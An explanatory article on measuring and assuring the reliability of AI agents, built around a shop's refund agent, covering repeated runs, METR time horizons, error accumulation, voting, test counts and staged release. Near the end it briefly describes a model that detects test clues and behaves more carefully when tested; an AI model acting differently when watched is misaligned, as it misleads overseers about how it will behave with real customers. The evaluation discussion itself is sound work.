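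Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness for each benchmark, and the choice of harness could affect the results considerably. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of programming tasks in a minimal harness and 34.9% in another. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test harnesses that developers use in practice, such as Claude Code and Codex.

Some of the measurements are open to doubt. GPT-4o, an older model, judged the safety violations, so those results have the usual weaknesses of LLM judging. Running the agents at temperature zero may have made some look more reliable than they would be at the settings where they are most accurate. The researchers corrected their calculation of outcome consistency after readers found a mistake in an early version of the paper, so figures for that measure from before the correction are best ignored.

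### The newest models

The newest models in the Princeton study, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in April and May 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google released in November, provides newer evidence. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting how many of the coffee mugs shown have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each made up of an original question and three variations on it (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

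The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. These five averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right on all four attempts at a question family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. The weaker models' scores dropped far more, and one fell below 20% even though it got nearly every family right at least once.

For the best models, most of the drop comes from multiplying the success rates of separate attempts, although Kelly and colleagues present it as a weakness that ordinary scores don't show. Four independent attempts, each with a 96% to 98% chance of success, would all succeed 85% to 92% of the time, which is close to what the researchers found. The errors seem to be scattered over many families instead of concentrated in a few. These models behave more like the erratic agent than the predictable one, so a developer can't simply list the questions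 to avoid.

The exam probably overstates how often these models fail at everyday questions, because the researchers looked for questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong. It also tests answers to single prompts, not agents that use tools. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A refund agent that only reads messages might therefore do considerably better than the exam results suggest, though an agent that has to decide from a photograph whether a kettle is cracked might not.

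On simple questions, at least, the best of the newest models have much better worst-case results than the weaker models in the same test, as the redundancy argument would predict. A pass rate of 92.4% over four attempts is still far below what the shop needs before it lets an agent pay refunds alone. None of the repeated-run studies of agents described here reports results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is still unknown whether agents built on the newest models are also more consistent from run to run.

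## How reliability changes as tasks get longer

Running the same request many times shows how much an agent varies, but not how its reliability changes with the length of the task. A kettle refund takes four steps, while a disputed delivery might take the shop's agent 100, because it has to compare the courier's records, the warehouse's stock counts and months of messages before deciding who should get money. Every extra step is another chance to make a mistake, so an agent that handles refunds well may still handle disputes badly.

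### When every step has to succeed

In the simplest model, a run of n steps succeeds with probability p^n, the same formula used for n runs without a failure. This product rule assumes that the run succeeds only if every step does, that each step succeeds with the same probability p, and that one step's result doesn't affect the others.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 96% of four-step tasks, 89% of 12-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 95% of 100-step tasks, it would have to get about 99.95% of steps right (the hundredth root of 0.95), which means one error in about 2,000 steps instead of one in 100.

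The formula applies only if one error ruins the whole task. Suppose the shop recalls 25 faulty kettles and the agent refunds each buyer in four steps. It has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in all 100 steps, but a mistake with one buyer doesn't affect the others, and on average 24 of the 25 get the right refund. In the disputed delivery, by contrast, one misread record can spoil the final decision.

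### METR's time horizon

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, because one agent may need ten tool calls for a task that takes another agent 40. METR instead measures a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

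In the version METR used in early 2026, each agent attempts 228 tasks several times. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. METR then fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

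METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

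Estimates of how long a task an agent can complete are very uncertain. In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of a little over one hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for the 12-hour figure as 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

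The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human task times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

### A constant risk per minute

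A shop can't use an agent that gets half of its cases wrong, so it would want to know the 99% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish this figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to calculate it in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He applied the product rule to human time, assuming that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Engineers call this a constant hazard. The success rate then halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon, as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

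success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / h)

The horizon for any success rate q is therefore h × ln(q) / ln(0.5).

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1/3 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | About 1/7 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | About 1/70 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 1/700 | 83 seconds |

Ord found that this model fitted METR's original data well. He suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the task, but he left open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of work. METR later found very similar growth in the 50% and 80% horizons, which is consistent with the model's prediction that the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon.

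The fraction itself is wrong, though. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) gives METR's first time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. For Opus 4.6, it would put the 80% horizon at almost four hours, but METR's curve gives little more than one.

Some of this gap comes from the way METR fits its curve, because a few failures on very easy tasks can flatten it. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, not far from the 2.9 hours that a constant hazard predicts. The choice of curve matters even more at 99%. A constant hazard gives Opus 4.6 about ten minutes, while extending METR's original curve gives less than one minute, so neither number is reliable enough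 to plan around.

Differences between tasks are a more serious problem for Ord's model. METR looked at tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in six out of six attempts on fewer than 2% of them. A 50% success rate at that length therefore depends largely on which tasks METR chose, and much less on the risk of failure accumulating during a run.

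Mixing easy and hard tasks also makes average success fall more slowly than the product rule predicts. Suppose the agent gets every step right in half of the shop's disputes and 98% of steps right in the other half. It averages 99% per step, but over 100 steps it succeeds in 57% of disputes instead of the predicted 37%.

The time a task takes a human isn't a steady measure of its difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. With a constant hazard, an agent that completes 99% of 2-minute tasks would complete only 86% of 30-minute ones. Ord's model is a reasonable first guess when a team knows only an agent's 50% horizon, but the shop can't use it to work out how many refunds will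 go wrong.

### Experiments that vary the length

Three experiments from 2026 made tasks longer on purpose, and they disagree about how quickly success falls.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports the closest match to the product rule. Mittal tested nine models, most from 2024, on artificial tasks with a known number of dependent steps, such as tracking account balances or applying a series of edits to a short text. In 10,664 runs, a p^n curve fitted better than the alternatives for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

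The product rule fitted some models badly on the task that most resembles an agent's work, in which the model follows a hidden chain of records and has to open each one to learn where the next is. Qwen2.5-72B reached the end of every chain with two or four links and 87% of those with eight. By the product rule, it should have completed 76% of the chains with 16 links, but it completed only 13%. Testing only up to eight links would not have revealed this drop.

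Mittal found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and argues that runs get riskier as they go on. But these averages include steps taken after a mistake, and the models rarely recovered from one, so a run that is still on track may be no riskier at step 30 than at step 3. Mittal's projections for production are also unreliable, because they predict 42% success over eight steps from an average accuracy of 61% per step, when the product rule gives 2%.

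In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Khanal, Tao and Zhou report that success falls faster with task length than the product rule predicts. They wrote 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 runs in total. In the basic harness, average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on those of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on those of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

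Their conclusion depends on treating each category as twice as long as the one before. Under that assumption, a model's predicted score is its short-task score squared for medium tasks and raised to the fourth power for long tasks. Six of the ten models scored below the prediction on medium tasks, but only two did on long tasks. The categories also differ by much more than a factor of two in how long the tasks take people. DeepSeek V3 solved 93% of tasks that take people up to five minutes and 80% of those that take two hours or more. With a constant risk of failure per minute, the product rule predicts that a 93% success rate at five minutes would fall to about 17% at two hours, a much steeper drop than the one observed.

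The likely reason is that human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. Average partial credit fell from 0.74 in the shortest category to 0.71 in the longest for document work, and from 0.90 to 0.44 for programming.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the steep declines to correlated errors, meaning that a confused agent tends to stay confused. But for a given error rate per step, correlation alone makes long runs more likely to succeed. If 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest never go wrong, the error rate is 1% per step and 99% of 100-step runs succeed, compared with about 37% if errors were independent. Lasting confusion lowers the success rate by stopping an agent from correcting its mistakes.

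In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and lengthened the tasks by adding subtasks. Across more than 3,100 runs, success rates held steady or fell gradually as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few subtasks on websites and considerably later with operating systems and databases.

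Poor planning and forgotten instructions accounted for many of the failures. In one example, a user tells the agent never to touch the part of a database that holds payments. Much later, the agent proposes deleting an index there, although the instruction is still in its prompt. The shop's agent could also lose track of "refund only to the original card" during a long dispute.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that the assumption of independent errors is a useful baseline but not an established law. It describes a pattern in which runs either go well or fail badly. Its clearest example is Vending-Bench, where an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures were not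 clearly related to how full the model's context was.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers lengthened. Mittal's artificial tasks consist of steps that depend on each other, so one wrong step usually spoils the rest, and one would expect something close to the product rule. Khanal and colleagues used more realistic tasks, some of which take a person hours but an agent only a few steps. Adding subtasks, as Wang and colleagues did, also gives the agent more to plan and remember, so each step probably gets harder as the task grows. Averages can also hide derailments. If 80% of runs go perfectly and 20% collapse, the overall success rate is 80%, which a small, steady error rate across all runs could also produce.

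The shop therefore can't use a formula to predict how an agent will handle 100-step disputes from its results on four-step refunds. It has to test the agent on disputes of different lengths, including some longer than the shop expects to see.

Two common remedies for failures on long runs did poorly in these experiments. Mittal shortened the history that the model received at each turn, and success then fell faster as tasks got longer. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad for important observations. The notepad improved none of the ten models on long tasks and made six worse, perhaps because writing and rereading the notes used up steps and space. Better-designed memory might still help.

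### Catching and repairing errors

The product rule assumes that mistakes are never corrected, so it can greatly underestimate reliability. A coding agent may write a faulty function, see a test fail and fix the function, so the finished program still works correctly. In the refund run, misreading an order does no harm if the agent notices the mistake before it requests the payment.

If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, and checks catch and repair 90% of those errors, 0.1% of steps leave an error behind. A 100-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time (0.999^100), compared with 37% without checks. Reducing the model's own error rate to 0.1% per step would have the same effect.

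Success on long tasks depends heavily on the share of errors that checks catch. If checks repair half of the errors, success over 100 steps is only 61%, compared with 37% without repairs. Chen and colleagues describe a healthcare system in which agents work in tiers modelled on nurses, doctors and specialists. The lower tiers absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors. At that rate, success over 100 steps would be only 47%.

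Checks can also introduce errors. If a check that repairs 90% of errors also spoils one correct step in every 1,000, success drops from 90% to 82%. An agent that rereads its own work may misread the same line again. Checks that use outside evidence, such as a test suite or a fresh query to the order database, should do better. Wiedmann and colleagues' result with a dedicated verification tool is consistent with this.

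Checks help the shop most just before an action that it can't undo. With a check after the payment, the shop can find out that £40 has gone to the wrong person, but it may not get the money back.

### Splitting a task into tiny steps

A more radical approach is to make each step so small that several copies of a model can vote on it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Their system correctly made all 1,048,575 moves in the shortest solution for 20 discs.

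In each call, the model received the current position and the general strategy, and returned one move and the resulting position. The system kept requesting answers until one led every other by a set number of votes. It also threw out answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since the model's reasoning had often gone wrong when it produced them.

The arithmetic shows why voting is so powerful. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), and the winner needs a lead of k votes. The chance of choosing a wrong answer is:

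error per step = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

At p = 99%, a lead of two votes reduces the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 9,800, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%. A lead of four gives about one error in 96 million steps, enough to complete the million-move puzzle about 99% of the time. This lead requires a little over four calls per step.

Few tasks suit this method as well as the puzzle. Somebody has to know in advance how to divide the task, and each step must need only a little information. The system must also recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for puzzle moves but hard for emails. Above all, the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one, and errors must be largely independent. If the refund policy is ambiguous about a customer who first complained on day 29, ten copies of the model may all give the same wrong answer.

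The shop could still use voting for parts of a dispute, such as extracting a delivery date from a courier's record or deciding which order a message refers to. It would have to hold the vote before any payment.

The gain from splitting a long task into short segments comes from checking or voting on each segment before the next one begins. Khanal and colleagues suggest that splitting could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 80% to the 93% it achieves on short tasks. But if a task needs four such segments and all must succeed, the success rate without those checks is 0.93^4, or about 75%, which is lower than the 80% for the whole task.

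### Results from real work

According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real work its staff delegated to them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set.

Faisal also reports calculations by the author and investor Ramez Naam from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

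METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. Real work often depends on knowledge of the project, and its goal may be vague. When METR added a task in which models design evaluations for METR's own research, its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. The refund agent's work falls somewhere in between. It has a written policy and a ledger that a program can check, but customers leave out details and departments disagree.

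Success rates on real work also depend on which tasks people delegate. If employees give agents harder work as the agents improve, success rates understate the progress. If employees don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, the rates overstate how well agents would do on all of the company's work.

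## How much testing is enough before release

No formula can predict how reliable the refund agent will be, so the shop has to test it and decide how much testing is enough. That decision starts with the failure rate the shop can tolerate, given the number of requests and the cost of each failure.

In the earlier example, the agent saves £2.70 on each request compared with a clerk. Suppose a failure costs £50, because £40 goes to the wrong customer and a clerk has to sort it out. The savings then cover the losses as long as fewer than 5.4% of requests fail. If a failure costs £2,000, the break-even rate is about one request in 740. The shop wants to gain from the agent, so its limits should be well below these rates. (Clerks make mistakes too, so strictly only the agent's additional failures count against it.)

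An average failure rate isn't enough to decide whether to release an agent, because some failures cost far more than others. At 99% success, an agent fails 20 of its 2,000 requests a day. Suppose a needless question costs the shop £1, a wrong refund £50 and a privacy breach £2,000. If the 20 failures are 19 needless questions and one wrong refund, they cost £69. If they are ten needless questions, eight wrong refunds and two privacy breaches, they cost £4,410, which is most of the £5,400 that the agent saves. The shop's earlier limits, four medium failures per 1,000 runs and one severe failure per 10,000, would rule out the agent with the privacy breaches.

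Teams don't always derive their thresholds this way. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate for an application built on language models, which requires each new version to succeed on at least 80% of test cases and pass at least 95% of safety tests. The paper calls the safety threshold "near-zero tolerance", but a 5% failure rate on the shop's live requests would mean 100 safety failures a day. It sets the threshold for citing sources just below the 88–95% that the system already achieved. This can detect a sudden drop, but it doesn't show that the usual level was good enough.

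### How many tests support a claim

Suppose an agent's true success rate is p. It passes n independent tests in a row with probability p^n. At p = 99%, the chance of passing 299 tests in a row is 0.99^299, just under 5%, and a worse agent has an even smaller chance. If the agent passes all 299, the shop can therefore be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 99% of the time. The general formula, rounded up to a whole number, is:

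n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

This leads to a shortcut called the rule of three. Because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f for a small failure rate f, n is about 3/f. If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is therefore probably below 3/n, and it may be far lower. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced.

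| Success rate to show with 95% confidence | Tests needed if none fail | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

A perfect score on a small test set is therefore only weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If the agent passes all 200 cases in the shop's golden set, its failure rate could still be 1.5%, or 30 failures a day. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) reports only three to five runs per task for most of its agents, and notes that an agent that succeeds in three out of three runs could have a true success rate as low as 29%.

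Good agents can also fail such a test. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. With 1,049 tests, the shop could allow five failures and still support the 99% claim, and the same agent would then pass 57% of the time.

The shop has to set both numbers before it starts testing. If it tries five versions of the agent, each with a true success rate of 99%, there is about a 22% chance that at least one passes all 299 tests by luck. Rerunning the same 299 cases after correcting a failure isn't a valid test either, because the developers have now fitted the agent to those cases. The 1% limit also depends on the grader noticing every failure. If it misses 40% of them, 299 passes support a failure rate below about 1.7% instead.

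### Repeated runs are not extra tests

Running 30 requests ten times each would take the shop less labelling than running 300 different requests once each, but it is more likely to miss requests on which the agent always fails. Suppose the agent always fails on 1% of the requests that customers send and always succeeds on the rest. The chance that it passes all 300 runs is 74% (0.99^30) with the 30 repeated requests and about 5% (0.99^300) with 300 different ones.

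Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. If the shop runs M tasks N times each, the variance of the average success rate is:

variance = v / M + q / (M × N)

Here v measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and q measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

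To calculate an interval that accounts for this, the shop first averages the runs of each task, then divides the standard deviation of those M averages by the square root of M to get the standard error. The 95% interval is the overall average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the shop runs 200 requests five times each and the overall average is 90%, the interval for the predictable agent from the earlier comparison, which always fails on the same tenth of requests, is about plus or minus 4.2 percentage points, however many times the shop repeats the runs. For the erratic agent, which can fail on any request, it is about plus or minus 1.9 points.

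This method fails when the agent passes every task, because the standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width. The shop should use the rule of three instead, with n as the number of different tasks. Ten rewordings of the cracked kettle request are closer to one task than to ten, so the shop should average their results first.

NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the institute's statistical guidance in February 2026, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has wider uncertainty intervals, so two models can differ significantly on a benchmark even when there is no good evidence that one is better in general. The shop needs generalised accuracy because its release decision concerns future customers.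 NIST also recommends considering a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system. In NIST's tests on 22 language models, this gave narrower intervals and helped to identify questions that might be faulty, though it required more assumptions.

### Telling two versions apart

Small improvements take many test requests to detect. Suppose a new prompt raises the agent's success rate from 90% to 92%. If the shop tests each version on a different set of requests, it needs about 3,200 requests per version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Detecting a rise from 90% to 95% takes only about 430 per version.

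Testing both versions on the same requests takes far fewer requests than testing each on a different set, because the difficulty of each request then affects both equally. If the new prompt fixes 4% of requests and breaks 2%, about 1,200 requests are enough to detect the two-point gain. The list of broken requests is also useful because it shows whether any of the new failures are serious, such as a payment to a stranger.

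Milletarì and Kundu's comparison of a model before and after further training shows how much it helps to pair results by task. The average success rate on 98 retail tasks rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, but each average had a standard error of about four points, so treating them as independent would not have shown a clear difference. When the results were paired by task, the difference was 3.9 points with a standard error of 0.8. A standard error that small probably reflects only the variation between runs of these tasks, so the difference on new tasks is less certain.

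The number of tasks a comparison needs also depends on the benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public results to find the smallest share of tasks that reliably led to the same decisions as the full set. That share was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for tau-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of programming tasks, even 95% wasn't enough, because 27% of the comparisons remained unresolved. When the threshold for a difference was ten points, 35% of SWE-bench Lite was enough. A team that cares only about large differences can therefore often use far fewer tasks.

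### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the reliability a team wants to show, and some systems would need more tests than anyone could run. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, a tester would have to run one copy for more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

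They also rejected two ways around the problem. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the trend. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. But if the trend continued, finding the last fault they had to remove to meet the billion-mission target would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have several teams write the same program independently and choose the output by majority vote. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

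Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, which also appeared in 1993, asked what a long period without failures is worth. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, they derived the chance of surviving a further period t after a failure-free period t₀:

chance of no failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So if the refund agent handles 3,000 requests (a day and a half of work) without an error, and the shop knows nothing else about it, there is only an even chance that it will handle the next 3,000 without one. An observer who wants more confidence needs other grounds for it, such as experience with similar systems, a simple design or a mathematical proof.

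Testing finds faults more slowly over time because the faults that cause errors most often show up first. After programmers fix those, the remaining ones are rare and each takes longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use.

Most agents need far less reliability than aviation systems do. The shop's strictest limit, one severe failure in 10,000 requests, is one every five days, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability. They also concede that testing can establish very high reliability for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. A refund agent fits this description because the shop can run hundreds of test requests at once. At 30p each, 30,000 runs would cost £9,000.

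Getting the right answers costs much more. At the half-hour of expert time per case used earlier, labelling 30,000 cases takes 15,000 hours. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) described the same shift in conventional software. Cheap computers had made very large tests feasible, so the main doubts were now whether the test environment and the source of right answers could be trusted. They also objected to being credited with a fixed limit on what can be shown, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. What a team can show depends on the system, the evidence the team can collect and the money it has.

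Other parts of the 1993 argument apply more strongly to agents. Littlewood and Strigini recommend changing a trusted design as little as possible, but a team that switches to a new model replaces the whole of the part it understands least. They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long period without failures can show that it didn't. This is a serious problem when the fix is an extra sentence in a prompt, because that sentence may affect how the agent handles any request. Voting also has the same weakness as before. Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so the shop can't assume a second agent will catch the first one's mistakes.

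The shop can get some of the outside evidence that Littlewood and Strigini ask for by using ordinary code that it can test exhaustively, such as a payment tool that refuses any card not on the order.

### When tests don't predict live behaviour

All of these calculations assume that test requests resemble live ones, but companies often find that an agent does worse in use than in tests. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports the results of an August 2026 survey of 140 people by VentureBeat, a technology news site. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that an agent or another feature built on a language model had passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Machine Learning Times reports that in an earlier wave of the survey, half of respondents had seen this happen,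 and the weakness respondents named most often was that evaluations didn't match real-world outcomes.

The 61% is the share of companies that had at least one release fail after passing tests, which shows that such failures are common among companies. It doesn't measure how often releases fail, because a company with one bad release in a hundred counts the same as a company where every release failed.

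Respondents also seem to have become more cautious. Among those whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% in August already allowed some production changes without human review if they passed automated evaluations, or were building towards this within a year, down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Some of the change may come from who answered, because different people chose to take part each month. For example, more of the August respondents made final purchasing decisions, although the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. One month's change in a sample this small is weak evidence of a wider trend.

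The simplest reason test results differ from live results is that the test tasks don't represent live requests. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 99.5% of simple requests and 95% of disputes. If disputes make up 10% of the test set but 30% of live requests, the shop will expect 19 failures a day and get 37. The shop can correct for this by measuring each kind of request separately and weighting the results by its share of live traffic. It also has to do this if its golden set deliberately includes extra fraud attempts.

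Many tests of conversational agents use a second language model to play the customer. A simulated customer usually answers the agent's questions promptly and sticks to the facts in its instructions. Real customers send blurry photographs, change their story, or reply three days later about a different order. A team can write some of this behavior into the simulation, but only what it has thought of.

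Test tools are also more reliable than real ones. A stand-in for the payment service might confirm every payment, while the real service sometimes makes the payment and then times out before confirming it. An agent that retries after the timeout will pay £80 for a £40 kettle, and no test with the stand-in will reveal this.

Scores can also be too high because benchmark data has ended up in the model's training data, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains. NIST's new programme hides its test data from developers for this reason, though its first three tasks involve image analysis rather than agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The shop's private cases are less likely to end up in training data, but its developers can still leak them by pasting failed cases into the prompt as examples. The shop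 should keep some cases that developers never see and use them only for release decisions.

Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested from clues such as a customer called Jane Doe, the order number 12345 or a payment tool with "mock" in its name. If the model is more careful when it detects a test, its results will overstate how well it will behave in production. Realistic names and records remove the obvious clues, but the shop can't be sure that it has removed them all. It can also compare the agent's test results with its behaviour on similar live requests.

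### NIST's guidance

NIST has published several documents on evaluation in 2026, two of them as drafts for public comment. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January that covers language models and agents. The draft groups its practices into setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

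The broader TEVV-Athlon draft followed in August. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own goals, and explicitly includes agents. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the stages. For the shop, they might work like this:

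1. Articulate and organise: the shop decides that it wants to know whether the agent can pay refunds under £500 by itself.
2. Define and construct: it defines failures and their limits, then chooses test cases and graders.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the tests.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it works out what the results support and what the tests left out.

The draft doesn't list standard tests that every system must pass, so a company can't satisfy it just by reporting a score. It also warns that a measure can stop being useful once people optimise for it, and recommends combining several methods, including tests in real conditions. Marks, who advises companies on risk, suggests asking what each evaluation was meant to find out and what it didn't test. This flexibility is reasonable, since a refund agent and a medical agent need different tests, but it leaves the organisation to decide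 how many failures are acceptable, which is the hardest decision.

NIST's earlier ARIA programme gives a better idea of what testing in real conditions involves. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes three levels: testing whether the system performs as advertised, having people attack or misuse it, and watching people use it in realistic scenarios. The third can reveal unexpected effects.

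### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets the shop collect evidence from real requests while limiting the harm from each failure. How cautious the shop should be depends partly on whether it can undo the agent's actions. In an interview published by the IEEE Computer Society, Debnath recommends more autonomy for tasks that are easy to reverse, such as drafting emails, and human oversight for irreversible ones, such as financial transactions.

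First, the agent runs alongside the clerks, who handle customers as usual. It receives a copy of each request and reads the real records, but its payment and email tools only log what it tried to do. Experts review the cases where the agent and the clerk disagree, along with a sample of the rest in case both were wrong.

This gives the shop a large, realistic sample at little expense. The agent would receive 4,000 requests in two days, and at the shop's limit of four medium failures per 1,000, the expected number of failures is 16. If experts find nine or fewer, the shop can be about 95% confident that the rate is below the limit. If they find 24 or more, the rate is probably above the limit, and the shop should stop and fix the agent. If they find 10 to 23, the shop should do a longer run, with its own pass mark fixed in advance. The shop should also stop this stage if the agent tries even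 once to pay a stranger, and wait until the developers understand why it happened.

To support the limit for severe failures, the agent would need about 15 days without a severe failure, provided that the requests are reasonably independent. A faulty batch of kettles, for example, could produce hundreds of nearly identical requests, which would not be independent. Programs can do much of this checking.

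Silent running can't test a conversation, because no customer answers the agent's questions, and it can't reveal the double payment after a timeout. So in the second stage, the agent actually handles a small share of requests. With 5% of traffic, or 100 requests a day, an agent that fails 1% of the time would make about one mistake a day. The shop should choose the customers at random, because giving the agent only easy cases would show little about how it handles harder ones.

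The shop should end this stage at once if the agent pays a stranger, breaches privacy or makes a duplicate payment, or if its rate of medium failures is clearly above the limit. If the shop checks the totals every day, it will sometimes stop a good agent after an unlucky week, but that is acceptable for the sake of caution. Expanding the release on the first day that the totals look good is a worse mistake, because a bad agent will sometimes have a lucky week. The shop should decide beforehand how many requests it needs before it expands. At 100 requests a day, it takes a month to reach 2,995.

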